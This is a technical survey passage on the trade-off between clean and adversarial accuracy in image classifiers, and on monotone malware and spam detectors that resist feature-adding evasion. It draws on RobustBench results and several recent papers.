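Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, the main ranking of defended image classifiers. They test each network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and accept results from stronger attacks designed for a particular network. The table shows the top network in each ranking, followed by a network whose architecture also has a published undefended version. All figures are percentages.

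| Dataset and limit | Defended network | Clean | Robust | Undefended, same architecture | Best undefended of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7 | 73.7 | – | 99.5 |
| | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.4 | 67.3 | 94.8 or 96.0 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.5 | 85.0 | – | 99.5 |
| | WideResNet-28-10 | 95.2 | 83.7 | 94.8 or 96.0 | 99.5 |
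| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.6 | 59.7 | – | 91.0 |
| | ResNet-50 | 64.0 | 35.0 | 76.5 | 91.0 |

The two numbers in a name like WideResNet-28-10 are the layer count and the width of the layers. The undefended WideResNet-28-10 and ResNet-50 in the ranking have zero robust accuracy. RobustBench has no ranking for ImageNet under an l2 limit.

These figures are still current, although the newest network in RobustBench dates from 2024, according to Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026). That paper is the source of the best undefended accuracies. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks the same WideResNet-94-16 first for CIFAR-10.

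The ranking of the most robust networks depends on the attacks used to test them. Bunzel uses only AutoAttack and ranks a different network first for CIFAR-10, with a robust accuracy of 75.3%. RobustBench ranks that network second and lists its robust accuracy as 73.1%, presumably because someone has found a stronger attack on it.

### Which comparisons are fair

The loss on CIFAR-10 is smaller under the l2 limit than under the l-infinity limit, but this does not mean that robustness is cheaper under the l2 norm in general. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. An attacker who changes all of them by 8/255 moves the image an l2 distance of

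$$\frac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74,$$

more than three times the l2 limit of 0.5. If the l2 attacker spreads the change evenly, each value can change by only about 2.3/255. However, this attacker can also spend the whole budget on one pixel value and change it by half the range from black to white, which the l-infinity limit forbids. Neither attack relation contains the other, so we can't say that one attacker is strictly stronger.

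Budgets under the same norm are not directly comparable between datasets either. The ImageNet limit is 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 limit. But an ImageNet picture usually has 224 by 224 pixels, so changing every value by the full 4/255 moves it an l2 distance of about 6.1.

The measured loss depends just as much on the choice of undefended network. The best undefended ImageNet classifier in Bunzel's comparison is CoCa, a large model trained on images and text. Its accuracy is 27 points higher than that of a defended ResNet-50, but most of this difference is unrelated to robustness. A fair comparison needs the same dataset, perturbation limit and architecture, and ideally the same training images and a similar amount of training.

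Bunzel calculated the average loss for 186 defended networks from 2018 to 2024 in several ways, in percentage points:

| Dataset and limit | Compared with the best undefended network | With the same or a similar architecture | With exactly the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
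| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Matching the architecture removes about a third to a half of the apparent loss. The middle column is less reliable than the last one, because about half of its matches are only approximate. For example, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an undefended WideResNet-70-16 and used 95.34% from the smaller WideResNet-40-8. One defended WideResNet-70-16 has a clean accuracy of 95.74%, so it appears more accurate than its undefended counterpart. But it was also trained on additional photographs, so the result doesn't show that robustness raised its accuracy.

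Even the exact matches compare networks from different laboratories. For the undefended WideResNet-28-10, RobustBench lists 94.8%, while Bunzel uses the 96.0% that the architecture's designers reported. Under the l2 limit, the defended version reaches 95.2%, slightly above the first figure and slightly below the second.

### Too few examples

One cause of the accuracy lost in learning is that robust classification takes more data than standard classification. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for a simple model in which the points in each class follow a normal distribution.

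Suppose an input has 10,000 features, and each equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results and uses the averages as weights $w$. The classifier predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$. The ideal weights are all equal, and they give practically 100% accuracy both on clean inputs and against changes of up to 0.5 per feature, so robustness to these changes doesn't require losing clean accuracy in this example.

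With a single training example, each weight is 1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. The noise largely cancels out over 10,000 features, and clean accuracy is already above 99.9%. An attacker can prevent the cancellation by moving every feature against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by

$$0.5 \times \sum_i |w_i|.$$

The average size of a weight is about 4.1, so the attack lowers the score by about 2 per feature. On average, a feature contributes only 1 in favour of the correct label, so the attack nearly always succeeds. With ten training examples, the weights are less noisy and their average size is about 1.5, so the attack lowers the score by only 0.75 per feature and robust accuracy exceeds 99%.

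The gap grows with the number of features $d$. If the variance of the noise grows with $\sqrt{d}$, one example is still enough for good clean accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy also grows with $\sqrt{d}$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning method can reduce this number by more than a logarithmic factor in this model. The additional examples don't all need labels. *Robust Alignment* proves for the same model that about $\sqrt{d}$ unlabelled examples can close the gap if a first classifier labels them.

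### How robust training can lower clean accuracy

In this example, a shortage of data only lowers robust accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can also make robustly trained models less accurate on untouched inputs than ordinarily trained ones. The result is for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. It holds even when the true rule is perfectly accurate and robust, and every manipulated training example has the correct value.

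A small calculation shows how that can happen. The true value is $y = x_2$, so the features $x_1$ and $x_3$ are irrelevant. The attacker can change $x_1$ by up to 10. The only training example is $(1, 1, 1)$, with the value 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, as is common in linear regression. At test time, the three features vary independently around zero, with variances of 1, 1 and 9.

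Ordinary training gives each feature a weight of 1/3. Robust training adds manipulated copies such as $(11, 1, 1)$, also with the value 1. The weights can fit these only if $x_1$ has a weight of zero, so $x_2$ and $x_3$ get 1/2 each. Robust training has correctly learned to ignore $x_1$, but it has also increased the weight of $x_3$, which varies the most. The average squared error on untouched inputs therefore rises:

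$$\text{ordinary: } \frac{1 + 4 + 9}{9} \approx 1.56, \qquad \text{robust: } \frac{1 + 9}{4} = 2.5.$$

The ordinary weights do much worse under attack. Their error is above 12 because changing $x_1$ by 10 shifts the prediction by 3.3, while the robust weights' error stays at 2.5. The true rule has no error with or without an attack, so the entire loss on untouched inputs comes from learning.

Robust self-training can remove this loss of accuracy by using unlabelled data. The ordinary model first predicts values for many unlabelled inputs. A second model then has to fit the labelled example and its manipulated copies exactly while staying as close as possible to the first model's predictions on the unlabelled inputs. In the example, the second model must give $x_1$ a weight of zero, and the weights of $x_2$ and $x_3$ must add up to 1. Because $x_3$ varies a lot across the unlabelled inputs,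 changing its weight from 1/3 would change many predictions. The closest match gives $x_2$ a weight of about 0.63 and $x_3$ a weight of about 0.37, and its error is 1.34.

| Training | Weights | Error on untouched inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.56 |
| Robust | 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Robust with unlabelled data | 0, 0.63, 0.37 | 1.34 |

The second model is more accurate than the one whose predictions it is trained to match, because the true rule also satisfies the robust constraints. Moving from the ordinary weights to the nearest weights that satisfy those constraints can therefore only reduce the error. Raghunathan and colleagues proved this for linear regression without noise. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, unlabelled images improved both the clean and the robust accuracy of adversarial training, though the proof does not cover neural networks.

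### More photographs and generated images

Comparisons within the RobustBench ranking suggest that training data matters a lot for large networks too. All the networks in this table are WideResNet-70-16s trained to classify CIFAR-10 images correctly despite l-infinity changes of up to 8/255.

| Training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Original images only (2020) | 85.3 | 57.1 |
| Also generated images (2021) | 88.5 | 64.2 |
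| Also further photographs (2020) | 91.1 | 65.9 |
| Also further photographs (2021) | 92.2 | 66.6 |
| Also better generated images (2023) | 93.3 | 70.7 |

The two networks from 2020 come from the same paper, so they give the most direct comparison. Adding photographs from outside the dataset raised clean accuracy by 5.8 points and robust accuracy by 8.7. In the paper's CIFAR-100 experiments, the gains were 8.3 and 6.8 points, and under the l2 limit on CIFAR-10, they were 3.8 and 6.0.

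The generated images come from diffusion models, which are programs trained to turn random noise into realistic pictures step by step. In 2021, these images helped less than additional photographs did. By 2023, diffusion models had improved, and the network in the last row outperformed those trained on additional photographs. It used 50 million generated images, according to a copy of the ranking in *Initial Query*, which is a thousand times as many images as in CIFAR-10's original training set. Training methods also changed between 2020 and 2023, so the difference between the first and last rows is not due to data alone.

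*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) also reports that adversarially trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, had lower error on both clean and attacked images when trained on more examples.

### Larger networks and their predicted limit

Network size mostly affects robust accuracy. A paper from 2021 trained three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10 with generated images:

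| Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 87.4 | 58.5 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5 | 63.4 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 88.7 | 66.1 |

Robust accuracy increased by 7.6 points from the smallest network to the largest, but clean accuracy increased by only 1.4 points. On ImageNet, both rise with size. Between the smallest and largest of four defended ConvNeXt networks in the ranking, clean accuracy increases from 72.7% to 77.0% and robust accuracy from 49.5% to 57.7%. Larger undefended networks are usually more accurate too, so a gain in clean accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the defence reduces clean accuracy by less.

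Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the WideResNet-94-16 that leads the CIFAR-10 ranking. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they fitted scaling laws, which are formulas for how robust accuracy depends on the size of the network, the number of training images and the quality of the generated ones. Researchers can use these formulas to help decide how to divide a given amount of computation between a larger network and more data. The formulas showed that earlier networks had used computation inefficiently.

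The formulas also predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90%, and that getting far beyond the present record by scaling alone would be impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues tested people on attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that people would also reach only about 90%, because some of the images no longer showed their original class. The human test was small, and the 90% prediction extrapolates well beyond the networks they trained. Still, the results suggest that even the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 allows some changes that alter the true label of these tiny pictures.

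The predicted limit is on robust accuracy and doesn't show how much clean accuracy a network must lose. The leading network's robust accuracy, 73.7%, is also well below that limit.

### Training on hard examples

Other researchers look for the cause in the training method. In adversarial training, some images remain hard because the attack still finds a version that the network misclassifies. A common explanation is that the network has not learned these images well enough, and that fitting them makes the boundary between classes too complicated. Many methods therefore give hard images more weight, but others attack them less strongly.

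Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, argue that adversarial training makes a network learn the hard images too thoroughly. They measured how far an attack moved the outputs of an 18-layer ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. After adversarial training, the outputs moved less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed. The opposite was true of a network trained on unmodified images and tested with random changes. Wang and Liu conclude that the decision boundary lies too close to the hard images, and that forcing the outputs to move even less will not help.

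The measurement doesn't establish what caused this. An image near the decision boundary can be misclassified even if the outputs barely change, so small changes may be common among the failures because those images were already near the boundary.

Their method, RPAT, adds a penalty that encourages the outputs to change at a steady rate between the original image $x$ and the attacked image $x'$. With $z$ for the outputs and $m$ for the image halfway between the two, the penalty is proportional to

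$$\big\| \,[z(m) - z(x)] - [z(x') - z(m)]\, \big\|^2.$$

It is zero if both halves of the change move the outputs by the same amount and in the same direction. The outputs may still change, as long as the answer stays correct.

*Robust Alignment*, which shares its first author with the RPAT paper, tests the role of images near the boundary more directly. It identified images that the network classified correctly but misclassified under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the training attack on these images hardly affected the network's robustness, and a suitably weak attack improved clean accuracy. Weakening it on all other images greatly reduced robustness. Full-strength training attacks on images near the boundary therefore seem to reduce clean accuracy without making the network more robust.

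The resulting method, RAAT, uses weaker attacks near the boundary. It also takes two copies of an image, alters them differently, for example by cropping or mirroring, then attacks both and blends the results. A penalty encourages the network's prediction for this blend to match the blend of its predictions for the two copies before the attack. The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 with 18-layer networks. The last row uses a slightly different version of the architecture.

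| Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.0 | about 0 |
| Adversarial training | 82.9 | 46.7 |
| RPAT (2025) | 83.2 | 48.0 |
| RAAT (2026) | 83.7 | 47.9 |
| Adversarial training with generated images (2021) | 87.4 | 58.5 |

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by about 10 points. New methods such as RAAT and RPAT recover less than one point, while the older method with generated images recovers more than four and increases robust accuracy far more. The new methods do somewhat better on harder datasets. RAAT raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 56.6% to 58.5%, and adding RPAT to Consistency-AT raised it by 3.2 points on Tiny-ImageNet. But adding RPAT to MART lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 77.9% to 75.4%, and RAAT left clean accuracy practically unchanged on both CIFAR datasets with a WideResNet-28-10.

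Some of these gains are no larger than the differences between reports of the same method. Wang and Liu report 82.6% clean accuracy and 51.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the strongest version of RPAT. *Robust Alignment* reports 82.3% and 50.8% for RPAT, and 82.8% and 51.7% for the strongest version of RAAT. RAAT's advantage in clean accuracy is 0.5 points with the *Robust Alignment* figures for RPAT, but only 0.1 with Wang and Liu's.

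Changing the loss function can have a larger effect. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports that, compared with TRADES, a new loss raised the clean accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-100 by 2.5 points and its robust accuracy by 1.1 points. On SVHN, the gains were 1.0 and 0.3 points. Since both accuracies rose, the networks trained with TRADES had not reached the best possible balance between them.

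Some new defences do not aim to reduce the loss of clean accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) presents a method that makes networks more robust by changing how they process signals internally. It reports a modest drop in clean accuracy, which it describes as a common trade-off in adversarial training.

### Mixing a standard and a robust network

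An undefended network is more accurate on untouched images and a defended one on attacked images, so it is natural to combine them. The simplest way is to average their class probabilities:

$$p(x) = \alpha\, p_{\text{robust}}(x) + (1 - \alpha)\, p_{\text{standard}}(x).$$

An attacker can make the standard network completely certain of a wrong class, but this adds at most $1 - \alpha$ to the probability of that class. The combined answer therefore stays correct if, on every image the attacker can produce, the robust network prefers the correct class by more than

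$$\frac{1 - \alpha}{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, the standard network can override the robust one only when the robust network's top class leads by 0.25 or less.

Suppose the robust network assigns an unaltered picture of a deer a probability of 0.45 for "dog" and 0.40 for "deer", while the standard network assigns 0.01 and 0.99. The mixture gives "dog" about 0.36 and "deer" 0.52, so the standard network corrects the mistake. The method works well if the robust network usually has high confidence when it is right and low confidence when it is wrong.

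MixedNUTS, published in 2024, strengthens this effect by transforming the robust network's outputs before mixing, and neither network needs further training. The table compares it with single robust networks from RobustBench that have the same architecture as its robust component.

| Dataset | Single network: clean / robust | MixedNUTS: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3 / 70.7 | 95.2 / 69.7 |
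| CIFAR-100 | 75.2 / 42.7 | 83.1 / 41.8 |
| ImageNet | 78.9 / 59.6 | 81.5 / 58.5 |

On CIFAR-100, mixing recovers almost 8 points of clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy by less than one point. An earlier method, adaptive smoothing, uses a third network to adjust $\alpha$ for each image. It reaches a clean accuracy of 85.2% on CIFAR-100 but lowers robust accuracy to 38.7%.

Much of the single networks' loss of clean accuracy is therefore unnecessary for their level of robustness, since the mixture has nearly the same robust accuracy and makes fewer mistakes on untouched images. However, a mixture needs two large networks, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the standard one has a different architecture from the robust one. Comparing the mixture with a single undefended network that has the robust one's architecture would therefore underestimate the remaining loss.

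### How much of the loss remains

Comparing three versions of WideResNet-28-10 gives a rough estimate of how much clean accuracy more data and better training can recover: one undefended, one adversarially trained on the original images alone, and one trained later with generated images. The perturbation limit is 8/255 under the l-infinity norm.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, clean accuracy | 96.0 | 80.8 |
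| Adversarial training on the original images, clean / robust | 87.5 / 51.0 | 60.0 / 27.3 |
| With generated images (2023), clean / robust | 92.4 / 67.3 | 72.6 / 38.8 |
| Original loss of clean accuracy | 8.5 | 20.8 |
| Remaining loss | 3.6 | 8.2 |

In both cases, the later network recovers about 60% of the lost clean accuracy and is also much more robust. On CIFAR-10, the recovered share is 68% if the lower figure of 94.8% is used for the undefended network. At least the recovered part of the original loss seems to have been a learning cost. The table does not separate the effect of the additional images from that of other training improvements.

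No similar estimate exists for ImageNet. Bunzel notes that 29 of the 30 defended ImageNet networks used no additional training data, so a shortage of examples may explain much of their loss, but hardly anyone has tested this. The average clean accuracy of defended ImageNet networks rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, but much of this improvement came with newer architectures that are also more accurate without a defence. The defended ResNet-50 is still 12.5 points less accurate than its undefended version.

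Part of the remaining loss may arise because undefended networks use patterns that attackers can easily change, like the many weak features in the model by Tsipras and colleagues. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared 18 undefended ImageNet networks from 2012 to 2017. The more accurate networks were generally easier to fool, and the size of the change needed to fool them fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the error rate. But the networks also differed in architecture, which affected robustness more than network size did. Within several families, deeper networks were slightly more robust to l-infinity changes, so more accurate networks were not always easier to fool.

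Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, changed the images instead, by inserting rows and columns of constant pixels into CIFAR-10 pictures. This raised the clean accuracy of an undefended ResNet-18 from 90.5% to 95.6%, but attacks then mostly exploited the inserted pixels. When Bai and colleagues reset these pixels to their original values after an attack, the network classified 86% of the images correctly. This does not make the network robust, because the attacker did not know about the reset and used most of the attack budget on pixels that it would restore. Without inserted pixels, the same type of network had a robust accuracy of almost zero. The experiment shows that a change that improves accuracy can also create new directions for attack. However, the inserted pixels carry no information about the picture, so a network does not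 need to be sensitive to them to be accurate.

The remaining gaps of 3.6 and 8.2 points are not estimates of the unavoidable loss of accuracy. The undefended networks were not trained on the generated images, and training on them might have made those networks more accurate and widened the gaps. Still more data or better training might make the defended networks more accurate and narrow the gaps. The unavoidable loss is also defined at the best possible robust accuracy, and on CIFAR-100 even the leading network misclassifies more than half of the images under attack.

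## Attacks that work in one direction only

Some attacks, such as adding unused calls to a program, cannot be undone, so the attack relation is not symmetric. Spam has a different asymmetry, because spammers try to make spam look like ordinary mail but nobody tries to make ordinary mail look like spam, so attacks come from only one class. An attack can have either asymmetry without the other. For example, someone who alters a banned picture's pixels to get it past a filter can undo every change, but people with permitted pictures have no reason to attack.

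### Three inputs and four relations

Suppose there are only three inputs. Input $x$ has probability 0.02 and label A, $z_1$ has probability 0.49 and label A, and $z_2$ has probability 0.49 and label B. For now, the attacker may start from any of them. The last column of the table gives the robust accuracy of the classifier that labels all three correctly.

| What the attacker can do | Highest robust accuracy | Best clean accuracy compatible with it | Robust accuracy of the correct labelling |
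|---|---|---|---|
| Turn $x$ into $z_1$ or $z_2$ | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Turn $z_1$ or $z_2$ into $x$ | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Both of these, but not turn $z_1$ into $z_2$ or back | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Turn any input into any other | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |

If only $x$ can change, the only conflict is between $x$ and $z_2$. The correct labelling gives up $x$, which lowers robust accuracy by 0.02. If the arrows point the other way, $z_2$ conflicts with both $x$ and $z_1$, because all three can end up as $x$. It is then best to give up $z_2$, so reversing the arrows lowers the highest robust accuracy by 0.47. Clean accuracy doesn't fall, because no protected input can become $z_2$ and the classifier can still label an untouched $z_2$ correctly.

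When the attacker can go in both directions, the conflicts stay the same, but the attacker can now change $x$ into $z_2$. A classifier that protects $x$ and $z_1$ must therefore output A at $z_2$, which lowers its clean accuracy to 0.51.

If the attacker can chain changes, so that $z_1$ can become $z_2$ by way of $x$, the correct labelling has lower robust accuracy, but the highest robust accuracy and the clean accuracy that goes with it stay the same. Without chaining, the correct labelling still protects $z_1$, so answering A everywhere gains 0.02 of robust accuracy and loses 0.49 of clean accuracy. With chaining, the correct labelling protects nothing, so answering A everywhere gains 0.51 of robust accuracy. The unavoidable loss of clean accuracy is 0.49 in both cases, but few people would accept it for a gain of 0.02. Wang and colleagues let their attacker make any number of edits in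 a row, so the relation without chaining cannot occur in their framework.

### When only one class attacks

If only one class attacks, the reachable set depends on the label as well as the input. It is $N(x)$ for an input $x$ from the attacking class and contains only $x$ for an input from the other class. Two inputs with different labels then conflict exactly when the attacker can turn the one from the attacking class into the other. For size-limited attacks, this reduces the maximum distance between conflicting inputs from $2\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, because the attacker can change only one of them.

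The row of ten inputs, five labelled A followed by five labelled B, shows how much this matters. As before, the attacker can move an input up to $k$ positions.

| $k$ | Both classes attack: highest robust accuracy | Unavoidable cost | Only A attacks: highest robust accuracy | Unavoidable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
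| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If only A attacks, the correct labelling is always among the best choices. It protects all five B inputs and the $5-k$ A inputs that cannot reach position 6, for a total of $10-k$. No classifier protects more, because there are $k$ separate conflicting pairs (3–6, 4–7 and 5–8 when $k=3$).

This depends on how common A and B inputs are near the border. If B inputs there were rare and A inputs were common, misclassifying the B inputs would be better, and clean accuracy would fall.

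### Adding features to a program

Suppose a detector sees only which features a program has, recorded as zeros and ones, and an attacker can add any number of features. If the attacker can change both malicious and harmless programs this way, every program can become the vector of all ones. No detector can then classify both a malicious program and a harmless one correctly under attack, so the highest robust accuracy is the share of programs in the larger class.

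If only malware authors add features, a malicious program conflicts with a harmless one only when the harmless program contains every feature of the malicious one. One example involves three phone apps and three features: reading contacts, sending messages and showing a map.

| App | Contacts | Messages | Map | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious app | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Map app | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
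| Messenger with a map | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

When both classes may add features, the best classifier protects the two harmless apps and has a robust accuracy of 0.6. It can still recognise the untouched malicious app, because the map app cannot lose its map to become identical to the malicious one. Clean accuracy is therefore 1.0, but the classifier catches no malware whose author adds a map.

When only the malware author adds features, the malicious app conflicts with the messenger but not with the map app. The best classifier labels the messenger malicious, because the messenger is rarer than the malicious app. Its robust accuracy and clean accuracy are both 0.9. The attack is weaker than before, but the unavoidable loss of clean accuracy has risen from 0 to 0.1, because this loss is measured at the highest achievable robust accuracy, which is now much higher. The correct labelling still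 has a robust accuracy of 0.6, so losing 0.1 in clean accuracy now raises robust accuracy by 0.3.

### Monotone classifiers

A detector is monotone if adding features never changes its output from "malicious" to "harmless". When only malware authors attack, and only by adding features, at least one monotone detector reaches the highest possible robust accuracy.

To prove this, take any detector $f$ and let $U$ be the set of malicious programs that it protects. Let $f'$ label a program malicious exactly when it contains all the features of some member of $U$. This rule is monotone and protects all of $U$, so it protects at least as many programs as $f$. It also correctly labels every harmless program that $f$ does. If $f'$ labelled such a program malicious, the program would contain all the features of a member of $U$, so the attacker could turn that member into it and $f$ would have to label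 it malicious too.

A monotone detector's clean accuracy equals its robust accuracy under this attack, since additions can't hide any malicious program that it detects. However, requiring a detector to be monotone can lower its clean accuracy. Suppose the messenger makes up 0.4 of all apps and the malicious app 0.1. The best robust classifier now accepts both harmless apps and detects the malicious app when it is undisguised, so its clean accuracy is 1.0. A monotone detector that flagged the malicious app would also have to flag the messenger, so the best monotone detector accepts the malicious app and has a clean accuracy of only 0.9. Both classifiers have a robust accuracy of 0.9.

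Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, extend the idea to other irreversible changes. They write $P \preceq P'$ if the attacker can turn program $P$ into $P'$. This relation is reflexive and transitive but need not be symmetric. A detector first computes features $\phi(P)$ and then a score $f(\phi(P))$, and it answers "malicious" if the score is at least $\tau$. They call it robust if

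$$P \preceq P' \text{ and } f(\phi(P)) \ge \tau \quad\text{imply}\quad f(\phi(P')) \ge \tau.$$

Their first proposition is that a detector is robust if no allowed change lowers any feature and the score never falls when features rise. The second, a converse, is that every robust detector can be written as a monotone function of suitably processed features. The converse gives limited information because any detector is a monotone function of its own score, so the score can always be used as the only processed feature. Robustness adds that no allowed change can take this feature from above the threshold to below it. The proposition doesn't show how to find useful features.

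EMBER, a widely used set of several thousand features for Windows programs, doesn't meet the condition on the features because it includes the proportions of different bytes. Adding text to a file lowers the proportions of bytes that the text doesn't contain, so a monotone score gives no guarantee. Gimenez and colleagues compared EMBER with 40 features that they chose because an attacker without the source code would find them hard to reduce. All the models are gradient-boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees. The researchers ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs that each detector had caught. AUC is the probability that a random malicious program gets a higher score than a random harmless one.

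| Features | Model | AUC without attack | Malware still caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 chosen features | Ordinary | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen features | Monotone | 76.2% | 100% |
| EMBER | Ordinary | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER | Monotone | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| EMBER, only features that no example attack lowered | Ordinary | 93.8% | 100% |
| EMBER, only features that no example attack lowered | Monotone | 86.7% | 100% |

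With all EMBER features, the monotone constraint lowered AUC by almost five points and did not improve robustness. Removing the features that attacks could lower helped far more, and an ordinary model without those features resisted every attack in the test. Only the monotone model has an argument for resisting untested attacks as well, and it holds only if those attacks cannot lower the remaining features.

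Some attacks lower one feature while raising another. An attacker who can swap interchangeable calls, as in the Sleipnir malware experiment, might replace CreateFile with CreateFileEx. Neither count is safe on its own, but their sum does not change. Gimenez and colleagues' ERDALT method learns such combinations from examples of attacks. It begins with a linear layer $L$ and trains it so that $L(\delta) \ge 0$ for every change $\delta$ that an attack makes to the features. If a series of attacks makes the changes $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$, linearity gives

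$$L(\phi(P')) - L(\phi(P)) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\delta_i) \ge 0,$$

so a monotone network on top of this layer is robust. The guarantee requires a finite set of possible changes, all known during training. In the experiments, ERDALT had an AUC of 93.0% and still caught 96.0% of the attacked malware, compared with 91.6% and 82.0% for an ordinary neural network.

### Detection rates of monotone detectors

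In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) trained and tested a monotone detector on over a million Windows programs. It caught 62% of malware while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless programs. They report that its detection rate was about 13% lower than that of an ordinary classifier that could use all features. The ordinary classifier's rate would be 75% if they mean percentage points, or about 71% if they mean a relative drop. The loss isn't due to the monotonicity constraint alone, because the detector also used only features suited to a monotone model.

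Microsoft says monotonic models are appealing because they look only for malicious features, so an attacker would have to remove some of those features to escape detection. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same idea to logs of running programs. Each new line in the log can raise the malware score but never lower it, so an alarm never has to be withdrawn while the program runs.

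In the same year as Incer and colleagues, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, built monotone detectors by forbidding negative weights. In the simplest version, a program with features $x_i$ counts as malicious if

$$\sum_i w_i x_i \ge |b|, \qquad w_i \ge 0.$$

A feature typical of harmless programs would normally get a negative weight. Here its weight can't go below zero, so the feature affects the threshold $|b|$ during training, but its presence in a program doesn't affect the decision afterwards.

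Fleshman and colleagues tested spam filters trained on two collections of emails and two malware detectors trained on two million files. The detectors were MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, and an n-gram model that looks for particular six-byte sequences. The attacker knew the model and could add as much content as needed.

| Detector | Clean accuracy, ordinary / non-negative | Share of attacks that succeeded, ordinary / non-negative |
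|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% / 89.4% | 95.4% / 0.6% |
| N-grams | 95.5% / 91.1% | 100% / 0% |
| Spam, 2006 emails | 96.5% / 82.6% | 100% / 0% |
| Spam, 2007 emails | 99.7% / 93.6% | 100% / 0% |

The ordinary models were easy to evade. Adding 41 byte sequences got every malicious file past the n-gram model, and seven words were enough to get spam past the 2006 filter.

The paper plots detection rates as curves and doesn't report them at fixed false-positive rates, but its other results allow an estimate. If half the test files were malicious, which roughly fits the published accuracies, all four malware detectors wrongly flagged 8% to 9% of harmless files. At these rates, non-negative weights lowered the detection rate from 97.2% to 88.8% for MalConv and from 98.7% to 88.5% for n-grams. A commercial product would need far fewer false alarms, so Incer and colleagues' figure at a 1% false-positive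 rate is more relevant in practice.

In theory, no attack on the non-negative MalConv should have succeeded. Fleshman and colleagues traced the 0.6% that did to the padding that fills short files up to a fixed length. The network had learned to treat padding as slightly malicious, perhaps because malicious files were shorter on average. Adding content replaced some of the padding, so the attacker was removing a feature as well as adding one.

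Later studies found more ways to evade the non-negative MalConv by adding content. *Mal2GCN* (2021), which applies non-negative weights to a network that reads programs as graphs, attributes this to MalConv's embedding layer. This layer turns each byte into a list of numbers, so the network as a whole is not monotone even if all its weights are non-negative.

The approach suits image classification even less well, because an attacker can change pixels in either direction and start from any class. Fleshman and colleagues found that it gives some protection against attacks that try to make a network very confident in a chosen wrong class, but they acknowledge that stronger attacks defeat it.

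### Newer results on phone apps

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, compare monotone and ordinary detectors on almost 225,000 Android apps from Google's app store. They trained the detectors on apps from 2021 and updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps. The table gives average results over the 30 test months from July 2022 to December 2024. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of malware that a detector catches and the share of its alarms that are correct. Only about a tenth of the apps were malicious, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of about 90% but an F1 of zero.

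| Detector | Clean F1, ordinary | Clean F1, monotone |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5% | 23.6% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% |
| Neural network | 37.5% | 13.1% |
| Maximum over 10,000 features | 42.9% | 35.0% |
| Maximum over all features (MalSets) | 48.1% | 38.4% |

The attackers transplanted up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps into each malicious one. An attacker with full knowledge of the model got at least 96% of detected malware past each ordinary detector in the table, but none past the monotone ones.

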